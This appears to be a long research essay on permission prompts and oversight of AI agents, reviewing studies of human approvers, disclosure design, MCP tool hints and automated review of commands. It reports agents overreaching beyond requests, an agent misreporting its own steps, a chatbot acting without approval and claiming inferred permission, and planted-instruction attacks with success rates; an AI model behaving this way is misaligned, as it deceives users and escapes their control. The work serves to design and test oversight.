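A language model made the decisions in the tests of Caper, and people may use an account of a command's effects differently. The most direct evidence on people comes from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues that compared a short description of an action with its exact arguments. Two further groups also saw the user's instructions and the steps that led to the action, and one of these groups was also told the consequence.

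### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals, six harmful and six harmless, from an agent that handled email, cloud documents or purchasing. The experiment produced 960 decisions.

- **Short description.** The screen briefly described the action.
- **Exact arguments.** It added details such as the file and the recipient.
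- **Full log.** It added the user's original instructions and every earlier step, in order of time.
- **Consequence statement.** It contained the same facts as the full log but arranged them around the pending action.

In the supplier invoice case, the consequence screen quoted the user's instruction to send the auditor summary totals only and highlighted the steps in which the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows. It also had a note just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The screen didn't label this as breaking the user's rule, so the volunteer still had to make that judgement.

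| Screen | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence statement | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

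Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, but decisions took more than twice as long and people found them much more demanding. Many volunteers who saw the short description couldn't have known that a proposal was harmful, because two thirds of the harmful proposals were harmful only in light of earlier steps that the description left out.

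The full log and the consequence statement contained the same facts, so comparing them is a better test of presentation. The raw difference was ten harmful approvals. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the trials, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the statement may have helped a great deal or not at all. The gain in comprehension is equally uncertain. There is slightly firmer evidence that people decided faster with the statement, by an estimated 5.4 seconds (interval 0.1 to 11.0).

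Besides the statement, the two screens also differed in layout. The consequence screen highlighted the relevant steps and placed the key information next to the buttons. Any benefit might come from the highlighting or the placement, and a better-arranged log might work as well. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and they describe it as exploratory.

### What the approvals were worth

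Approvals of harmless proposals also fell slightly with each screen, so general suspicion could explain some of the drop in harmful approvals. The ratio r accounts for this. The table also gives the information in each decision when half the proposals are harmful, as they were here. The approver then has one bit of uncertainty to remove. The last two columns apply the same rates to 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

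| Screen | r | Bits per decision at even odds | Harmful approved, of 100 | Harmless refused, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.60 | 0.13 | 55 | 825 |
| Exact arguments | 0.48 | 0.19 | 43 | 990 |
| Full log | 0.37 | 0.24 | 33 | 1,238 |
| Consequence statement | 0.28 | 0.30 | 24 | 1,403 |

People shown the consequence statement were better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones than people shown the short description. Their decisions carried more than twice as much information about whether a proposal was harmful, but 70% of the uncertainty remained.

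When harm is rare, most of the extra refusals fall on harmless actions. In the example with 10,000 requests, replacing the log with the statement would stop about 8 more harmful actions and refuse about 165 more harmless ones. Refusing about twenty harmless actions for each harmful one stopped may be acceptable if the harmful actions delete databases, but not if they leave stray files behind. These figures are rough because the difference of 165 is based on just two approvals in the experiment.

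They also assume that people would keep up the same effort. The volunteers worked for about 20 minutes, and half the proposals they saw contained something harmful. At 33 seconds per decision, thirty prompts in a working session would take more than 15 minutes, and a developer who had found nothing wrong in the last hundred would probably stop reading so carefully. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

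### Harm that people still approved

In a third of the harmful proposals, the harm was evident from the action itself, for example because the user had ruled out the recipient. Volunteers shown the full log approved 10 of 40 such proposals, and those shown the consequence statement approved 7 of 40. Both screens included the necessary facts, including the user's quoted instructions and the exact recipient, so these approvals must have come from inattention, misunderstanding or a different view of what the user wanted.

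The statement made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such proposals with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one short statement compresses a long chain too much. If an agent copies salary data into a spreadsheet, makes a chart from the spreadsheet and puts the chart in a slide deck, "the deck contains salary data" is true but may be hard to believe without seeing the steps in between.

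All the statements in the experiment were correct, but in practice a program has to work them out. Hossain and colleagues tested their program separately. It records which files the agent made from which others, and compares each proposed action's effect with the user's instructions. Of 120 harmful proposals, it flagged 107, missed 7 and marked the other 6 as undetermined. It wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless ones. When the record was complete, it flagged 69 of the 80 proposals whose harm depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when part of the record was missing.

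Hossain and colleagues also let this program block actions without asking a person. Out of 120 sessions containing an attack, the number in which the agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The cases differ from those the volunteers saw, but the result raises the question of what a person adds. The program can block any violation it recognises without asking anyone. If it misses one, the statement on the screen will probably omit the fact that would reveal the violation, and an approver who relies on the statement will miss it too. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases in which the program can't determine whether an action is a violation. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

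### Overreach described in plain words

Yan's experiment is less encouraging. Its 113 participants included people who decided on all 18 actions in a simulated day, people who first set standing rules, and people who had help from a model. The standing rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The model let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.

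Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions of each action's effect, such as "Read your private messages" or "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", so nobody had to decipher a command. The group that decided on everything blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for the group with the model's help and 39.6% for the group with standing rules. After adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with the model's help was not reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

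In the standing-rules group, the agent took 148 actions that went beyond the request. A rule had allowed 15 of them in advance, and a person had approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

One reason may be that the kind of consequence is a poor guide to whether the user wants a particular action. The airport ride the user had requested and the travel insurance nobody had mentioned both counted as spending money. Someone who had ruled out spending would have lost the ride, so "ask" was a sensible choice. But this can't be the whole explanation, because no task in the simulated day required private information, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it and then approved most of the agent's requests to read it.

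The group that set rules blocked less overreach than the people who decided on every action. Strict rules blocked 31 actions before anyone saw a prompt, which left more permissive people to answer the rest. This doesn't explain the difference, because it remains when those 31 actions are counted as blocked.

Participants may also have wanted some of the actions. A traveller might be glad of insurance without having asked for it. But when asked about similar actions before the simulated day began, some participants had said that the agent should never do them. In the standing-rules group, the agent later asked about 56 actions of a kind that the participant had ruled out, and participants approved 24 of them. Nearly half of the group approved at least one.

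The wording may have mattered here. The earlier question about messages described the agent reading "your private messages, which you didn't ask it to touch". In the prompt during the day, the agent just offered to read them. That prompt named the consequence but left out the fact that made it objectionable. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues' two more informative screens put the user's own instructions next to the action. Wording is only a possible explanation, because the earlier questions were also more hypothetical. It also doesn't explain why the standing-rules group approved more than people who saw identical prompts. Yan's data can't settle why, but people who have chosen "ask me first" may feel they have already been careful.

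Showing people fewer prompts didn't help either. In the group with the model's help, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, and participants approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than people who had to answer all 18 prompts. But no real money or messages were at stake, so participants had little to lose by approving.

Yan initially assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited some only for the standing-rules group. The gap was similar (25.0 points) in the original random sample, which had 16 people in that group.

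### Faster checks, and more confidence in wrong answers

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who check an agent's work after it has finished. Their agent, Magentic-UI, searches websites, fills in forms, and logs its steps with screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

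In the first, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several doubted the agent's work but decided not to investigate.

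The researchers then tried three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with references to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". It is easier to see from a flowchart that the agent visited the right website than that it misread a price there.

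In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant screenshot. The display also listed assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family didn't live in Washington State. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

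| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Judging by the averages in the paper, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They were slightly more accurate with the new display only because nobody rejected a correct answer with it, whereas two people did with the ordinary log. Those who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, although with so few people the interval for this difference includes zero.

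The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, and that doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the new display, people were as confident in the wrong answers as in the correct ones. The numbers are small, but *Waypoint* (2026) cites a similar result from programming, in which people with an AI assistant wrote code with more security flaws and rated it more secure.

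The green ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own log, so the display showed a tick even when the log wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the facts came from an independent record and the screen gave no verdict. People's confidence in that experiment matched their accuracy better with the consequence statement than with the log. The tasks and people also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

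### When is checking cheaper than trusting?

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether explanations stop people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. Explanations often fail to do this, and sometimes they make people accept more mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. People would then skip an explanation and trust the system if the explanation took as much work to check as the task itself, but would use it if it made checking much easier than doing the task.

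In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes, showing people the path made no difference, since they could easily solve the mazes alone. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the same in medium-sized mazes but didn't find it. When they replaced the drawn path with written directions ("left, left, up, right") containing the same information, people accepted as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation at all. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also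 accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The written directions are like a shell command that an expert could decode with patience. All the information is there, but checking it takes so long that many people skip it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reached a similar view from a review of earlier experiments. Among 29 tasks, it found five clear cases in which an explanation helped a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In all five, the explanation let people verify the answer, as when a system names Einstein's birthplace and quotes the sentence from a trusted source. Most of the other explanations highlighted the information that had influenced the AI, which may show people how it reached an answer but not whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations into checkable and uncheckable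 after the results were known, so the pattern may look clearer than it is.

They also point out that an explanation can make one claim checkable and leave another open. Suppose an AI is asked which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Drawing a path to one exit proves that it is reachable, but to show that it is the nearest, the AI would have to draw the shortest path to all three. Similarly, "This command deletes the `build` folder" may be true and easy to confirm, but the approver also needs to know that the command deletes nothing else. Showing this was the advantage of Caper's observed reports over predictions.

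An explanation that only argues for an answer can do harm. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. They varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with correct answers |
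|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Sources were the only addition that clearly lowered agreement with wrong answers while raising agreement with correct ones. But 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source, so making evidence available evidently isn't enough to get most people to look at it. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Clicking roughly doubled the time people spent. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the low scores are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

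### Watching the code run

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of this idea on code. Seventeen people, mostly students, used an editor that suggested Python code. For eight of them, the editor also showed the value of each variable next to the line that produced it and updated the values as they typed. The other nine could run the code and print whatever they wanted to see. Both groups could therefore get the same information, but the second group had to do more work to get it.

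In two tasks, everyone received the same five suggestions. In one, all five were wrong. The code was supposed to find the most common pair of letters in a text and break ties by choosing the pair that comes first alphabetically. Three people without the live display accepted a suggestion that ignored the rule for ties. One of them had never run the code, and another had relied on a comment that wrongly described the code as breaking ties alphabetically. In the other task, three people without the live display ran out of time before they finished checking. Nobody with the live display failed in either way.

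With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each task). But it fits the idea that people decide better when checking takes less effort, and so does the way people failed. One person had to change a print statement and rerun the program for every suggestion, and lost track of which ones had looked promising. In the data table task, people with the display spent a smaller share of their time reading the suggestions (14% against 30%), because they could look at the results instead.

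The live display is limited for approvals because the code has to run first. An approver could see something similar only if the command ran in a copy of the system.

### How well this explains approvals

The idea fits Hossain and colleagues' results fairly well. The full log let people check actions that nobody could have checked from a short description, and the consequence statement then made checking a little quicker. The idea may also explain why the personal photos in Harbach's study had some effect on people who ignored lists of permissions, although fear could explain that too.

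This explanation fits the study of Magentic-UI less well. The new display helped people find their way around the log, but they caught no more errors. The display may also have made trusting easier, because a row of green ticks gives someone who doesn't want to read the log a reason not to. The explanation hardly explains Yan's results either, because "Read your private messages" takes no effort to understand, and those participants allowed it knowing what would happen.

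People seem to weigh effort against benefit in ordinary work with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Some described paying less attention without noticing it at the time, which doesn't sound like a deliberate choice.

Forcing people to make an effort may not solve the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tried this, for example by making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, and they performed best with the versions they liked least.

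If approvers do weigh costs and benefits, a simple rule describes when checking is worth their time:

time to check < chance of harm × chance of noticing it × time lost if it happens

Suppose a check takes 33 seconds and reveals three quarters of the harmful actions, roughly as with the consequence statement, and that each harmful action loses an hour of work. If half the proposals are harmful, a check saves 1,350 seconds on average. If only one in a hundred is harmful, it saves 27 seconds, which is less than the check takes, so it would be sensible for an approver to stop checking. The good results from experiments with many harmful proposals may therefore not carry over to a normal working day, even if people are no lazier there.

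If a harmful action would destroy a day's work, checking saves 216 seconds on average at the same 1% risk. But approvers have to guess the possible loss before they decide whether to check, and their guesses about commands can be badly wrong. A developer who assumes that `make clean` can only delete build files sees no reason to spend even ten seconds reading the Makefile. They would first need some sign that the source code is at risk, and it would have to be as hard to miss as the blue line in the mazes.

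## What should an agent disclose when it asks for approval?

A permission prompt can warn the approver that something valuable is at risk, but a prompt that listed everything of possible interest would be too long to read. A simple test for including a fact is whether it might plausibly turn out in a way that would change the approver's decision.

The name of the database passes this test, because someone who would approve a deletion in a test copy might refuse it in the live system. The number that the operating system gives each running program fails, because no value of it would matter to the approver. A fact should also be worth the time it takes to read:

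Σ P(v) × G(v) > reading time

The sum runs over the values v that would change the decision. P(v) is the chance that the fact has that value, and G(v) is the time the approver saves by deciding differently. Suppose one deletion in a thousand targets the live database by mistake and would take eight hours to repair. Showing the database's name then saves an average of about 29 seconds per deletion and takes perhaps one second to read.

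A harness could save space by naming the database only when it is the live one. But it would then also have to report when it couldn't determine which database the command would reach. Otherwise, the approver would take a missing name to mean that the command would reach a test copy.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court set a similar test for doctors. A doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor usually withheld this risk because patients who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. Under the test above, that is the reason to disclose it. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. It added that doctors don't fulfil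 their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely demanding a signature. An agent comes close to doing both when it shows an approver a dense shell command and a "yes" button.

### What passes the test

The prompt should include the exact command because a description can hide a mistake in the command, such as the unescaped tilde that led to the loss of one user's home directory. Commands are slow to read, so the command can come below a plain statement of its effects. The harness should also expand anything the shell would expand, such as variables. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer in auto mode blocks a command like `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"` if the conversation it receives doesn't give the variable's value. The agent can try again with the full path written out, which would also help a human approver.

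The approver should see the user's own instruction next to the action. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting it word for word, so that people compare the action with what they asked for rather than with their memory of it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of developers were less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task. A quotation takes little time to read, but after forty messages someone has to choose which one to quote. A restriction such as "don't push" can also get lost. In Claude Code's auto mode, it works only while that message remains in the conversation, and the program may drop old messages to shorten a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to save the restriction as a rule.

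The request should give both counts and names for the effects, because an approver can tell from a count that a command affects too much and from a name that it affects the wrong thing. It should also include what the command reads and sends. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (61.7%) would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and they couldn't tell from a list of changed files that a command reads a password file. Effects take the most work to disclose, since the harness has to obtain a preview and the approver may face a long list. It helps to show the totals first and let the approver open the full list.

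An agent can name the environment in one line. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so naming the wrong one could easily mislead them. Someone has to record which machines are live, because `db-2` means nothing to most approvers, and keep that record up to date, because an outdated "test" label is worse than no label.

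Approvers also need to know what they can't undo. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and saved versions of the code to recover from mistakes, and the researchers recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer. But approvers can be falsely reassured, as Grigorev was when he counted on backups that disappeared along with the database. An approver can check a specific disclosure such as "Backup from 03:00, stored in a separate account", but not the word "reversible" alone.

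A list of effects looks complete unless it includes what is missing, so Hossain and colleagues want prompts to show where evidence is lacking. But almost every command has some unknown effect, and people would soon skip a standard warning about it, so the prompt should name the particular gap, for example that the harness blocked a request to the payment company and the amount is unknown.

The agent can also disclose, in a few words, how and when the harness obtained the preview. A trial run from five minutes ago gives the approver better grounds than a model's prediction for believing that the command will have no other effects. In the tests of Caper, this information strongly affected the model approver's decisions, but nobody seems to have tested whether it affects people's decisions.

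### One prompt, rewritten

The online shop's deletion shows the difference. A bare prompt might look like this:

```
Bash command

  psql -c "DELETE FROM customers WHERE source = 'import'
           AND last_login IS NULL"
  Remove unused imported accounts

This command requires approval.
  Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No
```

With the seven items, and some invented details, it could become:

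```
Delete 1,900 customers and 7,400 orders from the LIVE shop?

Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the imported accounts that nobody uses." The agent's approval request should say that the command will delete 1,900 customers and the 7,400 orders they placed, the newest from yesterday at 16:40, and should link to a list of each. It should name the database, `shop-live`, and explain that the deletion can be undone only from the 03:00 backup, which lacks today's orders. The agent should also disclose that it doesn't know whether other programs use these customer records, and that it checked the effects in a trial run at 14:02, which it then rolled back. The request should include the command itself: `psql -c "DELETE FROM customers WHERE source = 'import' AND last_login IS NULL"`.

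  Yes, this once / No, try another way / No, don't delete customers
```

The owner can now see that somebody used one of these accounts yesterday. The prompt doesn't label the deletion a mistake, because the harness has no way to determine what the owner meant by "nobody uses". The harness can find the newest date in each affected table without any information about how the shop works, although that date won't always be the fact that matters.

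The two refusal options follow a suggestion by Salerno and colleagues that users be able to reject either a single action or the whole approach. This preview omits "Don't ask again" because it describes only one run.

The new prompt is several times longer than the old one, so it would be a poor choice for simple commands such as `mkdir reports`. Nobody has tested all seven items together, although Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen included several of them.

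### Who should write it

In the bare prompt, the agent wrote "Remove unused imported accounts". It wrongly assumed that an account without a login was unused, and based both the command and the description on that assumption. A longer description would probably repeat the mistake.

An agent can also misreport what it has done. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and the screen. In one case, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

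Anthropic hides the agent's messages and its descriptions of commands from auto mode's reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it also saw the agent's messages and tool outputs. Yet the sample prompt for human approvers includes the agent's description of the command.

The author of a tool can describe it instead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, such as a calendar or a file store. The program that provides the tools, called a server, can attach four hints to each one:

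| Hint | What it tells the agent's software | If the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | Assume that it makes changes |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something | Assume that they can |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | Assume that it isn't |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside systems | Assume that it does |

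The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires software to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server could label a tool read-only even though the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during development how software could use a hint it couldn't trust. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project answers in a blog post that hints can guide the software's behaviour, but any guarantee has to come from something like a sandbox. In practice, most software trusts any server the user has chosen to install.

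As of March 2026, no MCP software displayed the hints in its approval prompts. Software most often used them to decide whether to ask for approval at all, so a false "read-only" hint can remove the prompt. Even an accurate hint describes the tool, not the particular call. A shell tool can run both `ls` and `rm -rf src`, so its author has to label it as destructive, and that label doesn't help an approver tell the two commands apart.

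A record made by an independent monitor is better suited to the approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, for example, never reads the agent's account of its own actions. The monitor must record how the agent made each file as well as where the data came from, because a file of invoice totals and a file of raw invoice rows can both come from the same invoices.

A monitor can miss effects, as theirs did in some tests, and it can't show why the agent is requesting an action. The agent can supply that reason, provided the prompt labels it as the agent's. Without a label, people may mistake the reason for the harness's finding, much as some Android users in Elbitar and colleagues' study misjudged who had written an app's explanation.

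### Tying the approval to the action

The action that runs can differ from the one the user approved, and then even an accurate prompt is of little use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses this problem for electronic payments. Article 5, as the European Banking Authority quotes it, requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, that the authorisation code be specific to both, and that the bank accept the code only for that amount and payee. If a criminal changes the account number after the payer has agreed, the code no longer matches the payment. The rule doesn't prescribe any particular technology.

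The regulation still applied in early November 2026, with amendments from 2022 and 2023, but the EU was replacing the directive it was based on. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member states' governments adopted their position on the new payment laws on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament's website still listed that step as pending.

Claude Code has a partial equivalent of the payment rule. It can refuse to run a command that a user's add-on changed after the reviewer checked it. But the text of a command often leaves out important effects, while the amount and payee cover nearly everything that matters about a payment. To match the payment rule, a harness would have to tie the approval to the effects it displayed. A saved Terraform plan already does much of this. Checking the row counts again before committing the shop's deletion would too.

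### What products show now

Commercial agents disclose much less than this. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to ask constantly or to make decisions the user couldn't see. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without asking.

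The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it didn't always ask. In one test it created an email draft without asking, and when the researchers asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. A draft is harmless, but the only way for users to stop the chatbot from using a tool without asking was to block the tool. Codex was more open about this because its automatic review had its own switch, which was off by default, although users couldn't turn it on for only some tools.

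In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, so many users will see few prompts for individual actions. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list. The agent usually receives only the name of the rule that applied, such as "Data Exfiltration".

Auto mode looks up some of the facts that a good approval prompt would contain. Before a command that could discard unsaved work in a code repository, the program checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. It also checks whether a code upload would go to a public or private repository. The program could show a human approver the same facts.

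### When to ask

A well-written prompt can still come too late. Seven of the eight people Zhou and colleagues observed disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually looked through the steps from the start to find the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it. This happens often, because if each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only about 35% of the time.

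Zhou and colleagues built a model that determines when an agent should pause for the user to check its work. It estimates how likely each step is to go wrong, how long a check takes, and how long the user and agent would need to find an error and redo the work. It then picks the set of checks with the lowest expected total time. In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checks, a task took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the extra checks.

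The extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Each check was also quicker, because people had fewer steps to review.

The model measures losses only in time, which makes sense for a shopping basket but not for a deleted database. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other losses and require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. For commands, that means asking just before any effect the user can't undo, even if asking later would save time according to the model.

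Reviewing a plan before the agent starts can prevent the most wasted work. Users also reject plans far more often than commands. But a plan that includes "remove the unused accounts" leaves out the same information as the agent's description of the command. In Claude Code, a user who accepts a plan can choose auto mode or approve each edit by hand. That choice determines who reviews the later actions, but it doesn't limit what those actions may delete or send.

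Under the payment rule, one code can cover a whole batch of payments, but it must be specific to the total amount and the payees, according to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*. Approval of a plan could work the same way. The user might allow the agent to delete files under `build/` and change the test database but not to send anything, and the harness would ask again only if a command went beyond those limits. The user would answer fewer prompts, and each new one would mean that a command fell outside the plan.

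### The case for automated review instead

Having a model review commands may still be better than improving the prompt people see. A model reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Its developers can also improve it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

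Automatic review also helped in tests of planted instructions, which are meant to make an agent work for an attacker. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, these attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.83% of the time with automatic review. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the Claude result shows little about what auto mode adds.

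Sandboxes also have the advantage of not depending on anyone's judgement. A command that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whatever a person or a model approves. But Anthropic points out that someone must configure each new ability, and that work that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, such as a thesis the agent has to work on.

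Known miss rates for automated review vary widely. The highest comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios. The scenarios differed in how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was, among other things.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – |
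| Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes | 7% | – |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | – |
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees | – | 0.4% |
| Stress test, 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The stress test is an outlier partly because it counted every action, including file edits that auto mode allows without consulting the reviewer. Among the kinds of action that do go to the reviewer, auto mode still missed 70.3%. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the test used an older model, came before the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks, and is known here only from a second-hand summary. But the current reviewer missed a similar share of out-of-scope actions, 67%, in the small test described earlier. Automated review seems good at recognising a dangerous command but much less reliable at judging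 whether the user authorised it.

Anthropic's analysis of its own misses supports this. In most of the cases it examined, the reviewer had noticed the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't mentioned a force-push, which can overwrite colleagues' work. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

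The best argument for keeping a person involved is that the user can say what they wanted, while the reviewer can only infer it. People don't always use this advantage. Yan's participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. They may do better if the agent asks them directly whether they want a specific consequence: "You asked me to clean up the PR. This would erase three of Priya's commits. Do you want that?"

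A reviewer could also make such prompts rare enough that people read them. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 commands are harmful. With a miss rate of 17% and a false block rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would flag 83 harmful commands and about 40 harmless ones. If a person saw only the flagged commands, about two-thirds would be harmful, which is good reason to pay attention. At the stress test's rates, the reviewer would flag 19 harmful commands and about 1,960 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the prompts would be for harmful commands, the same share as without a reviewer.

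Even with the better reviewer, asking people for approval would let some harmful commands through. If people responded as they did to Hossain and colleagues' consequence statement, they would approve about 20 of the 83 harmful commands and 34 of the 40 harmless ones, all of which the reviewer would otherwise have blocked. That may be acceptable for a force-push to a private branch, but not for sending customer data to a stranger. Auto mode already blocks actions of the second kind, and a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
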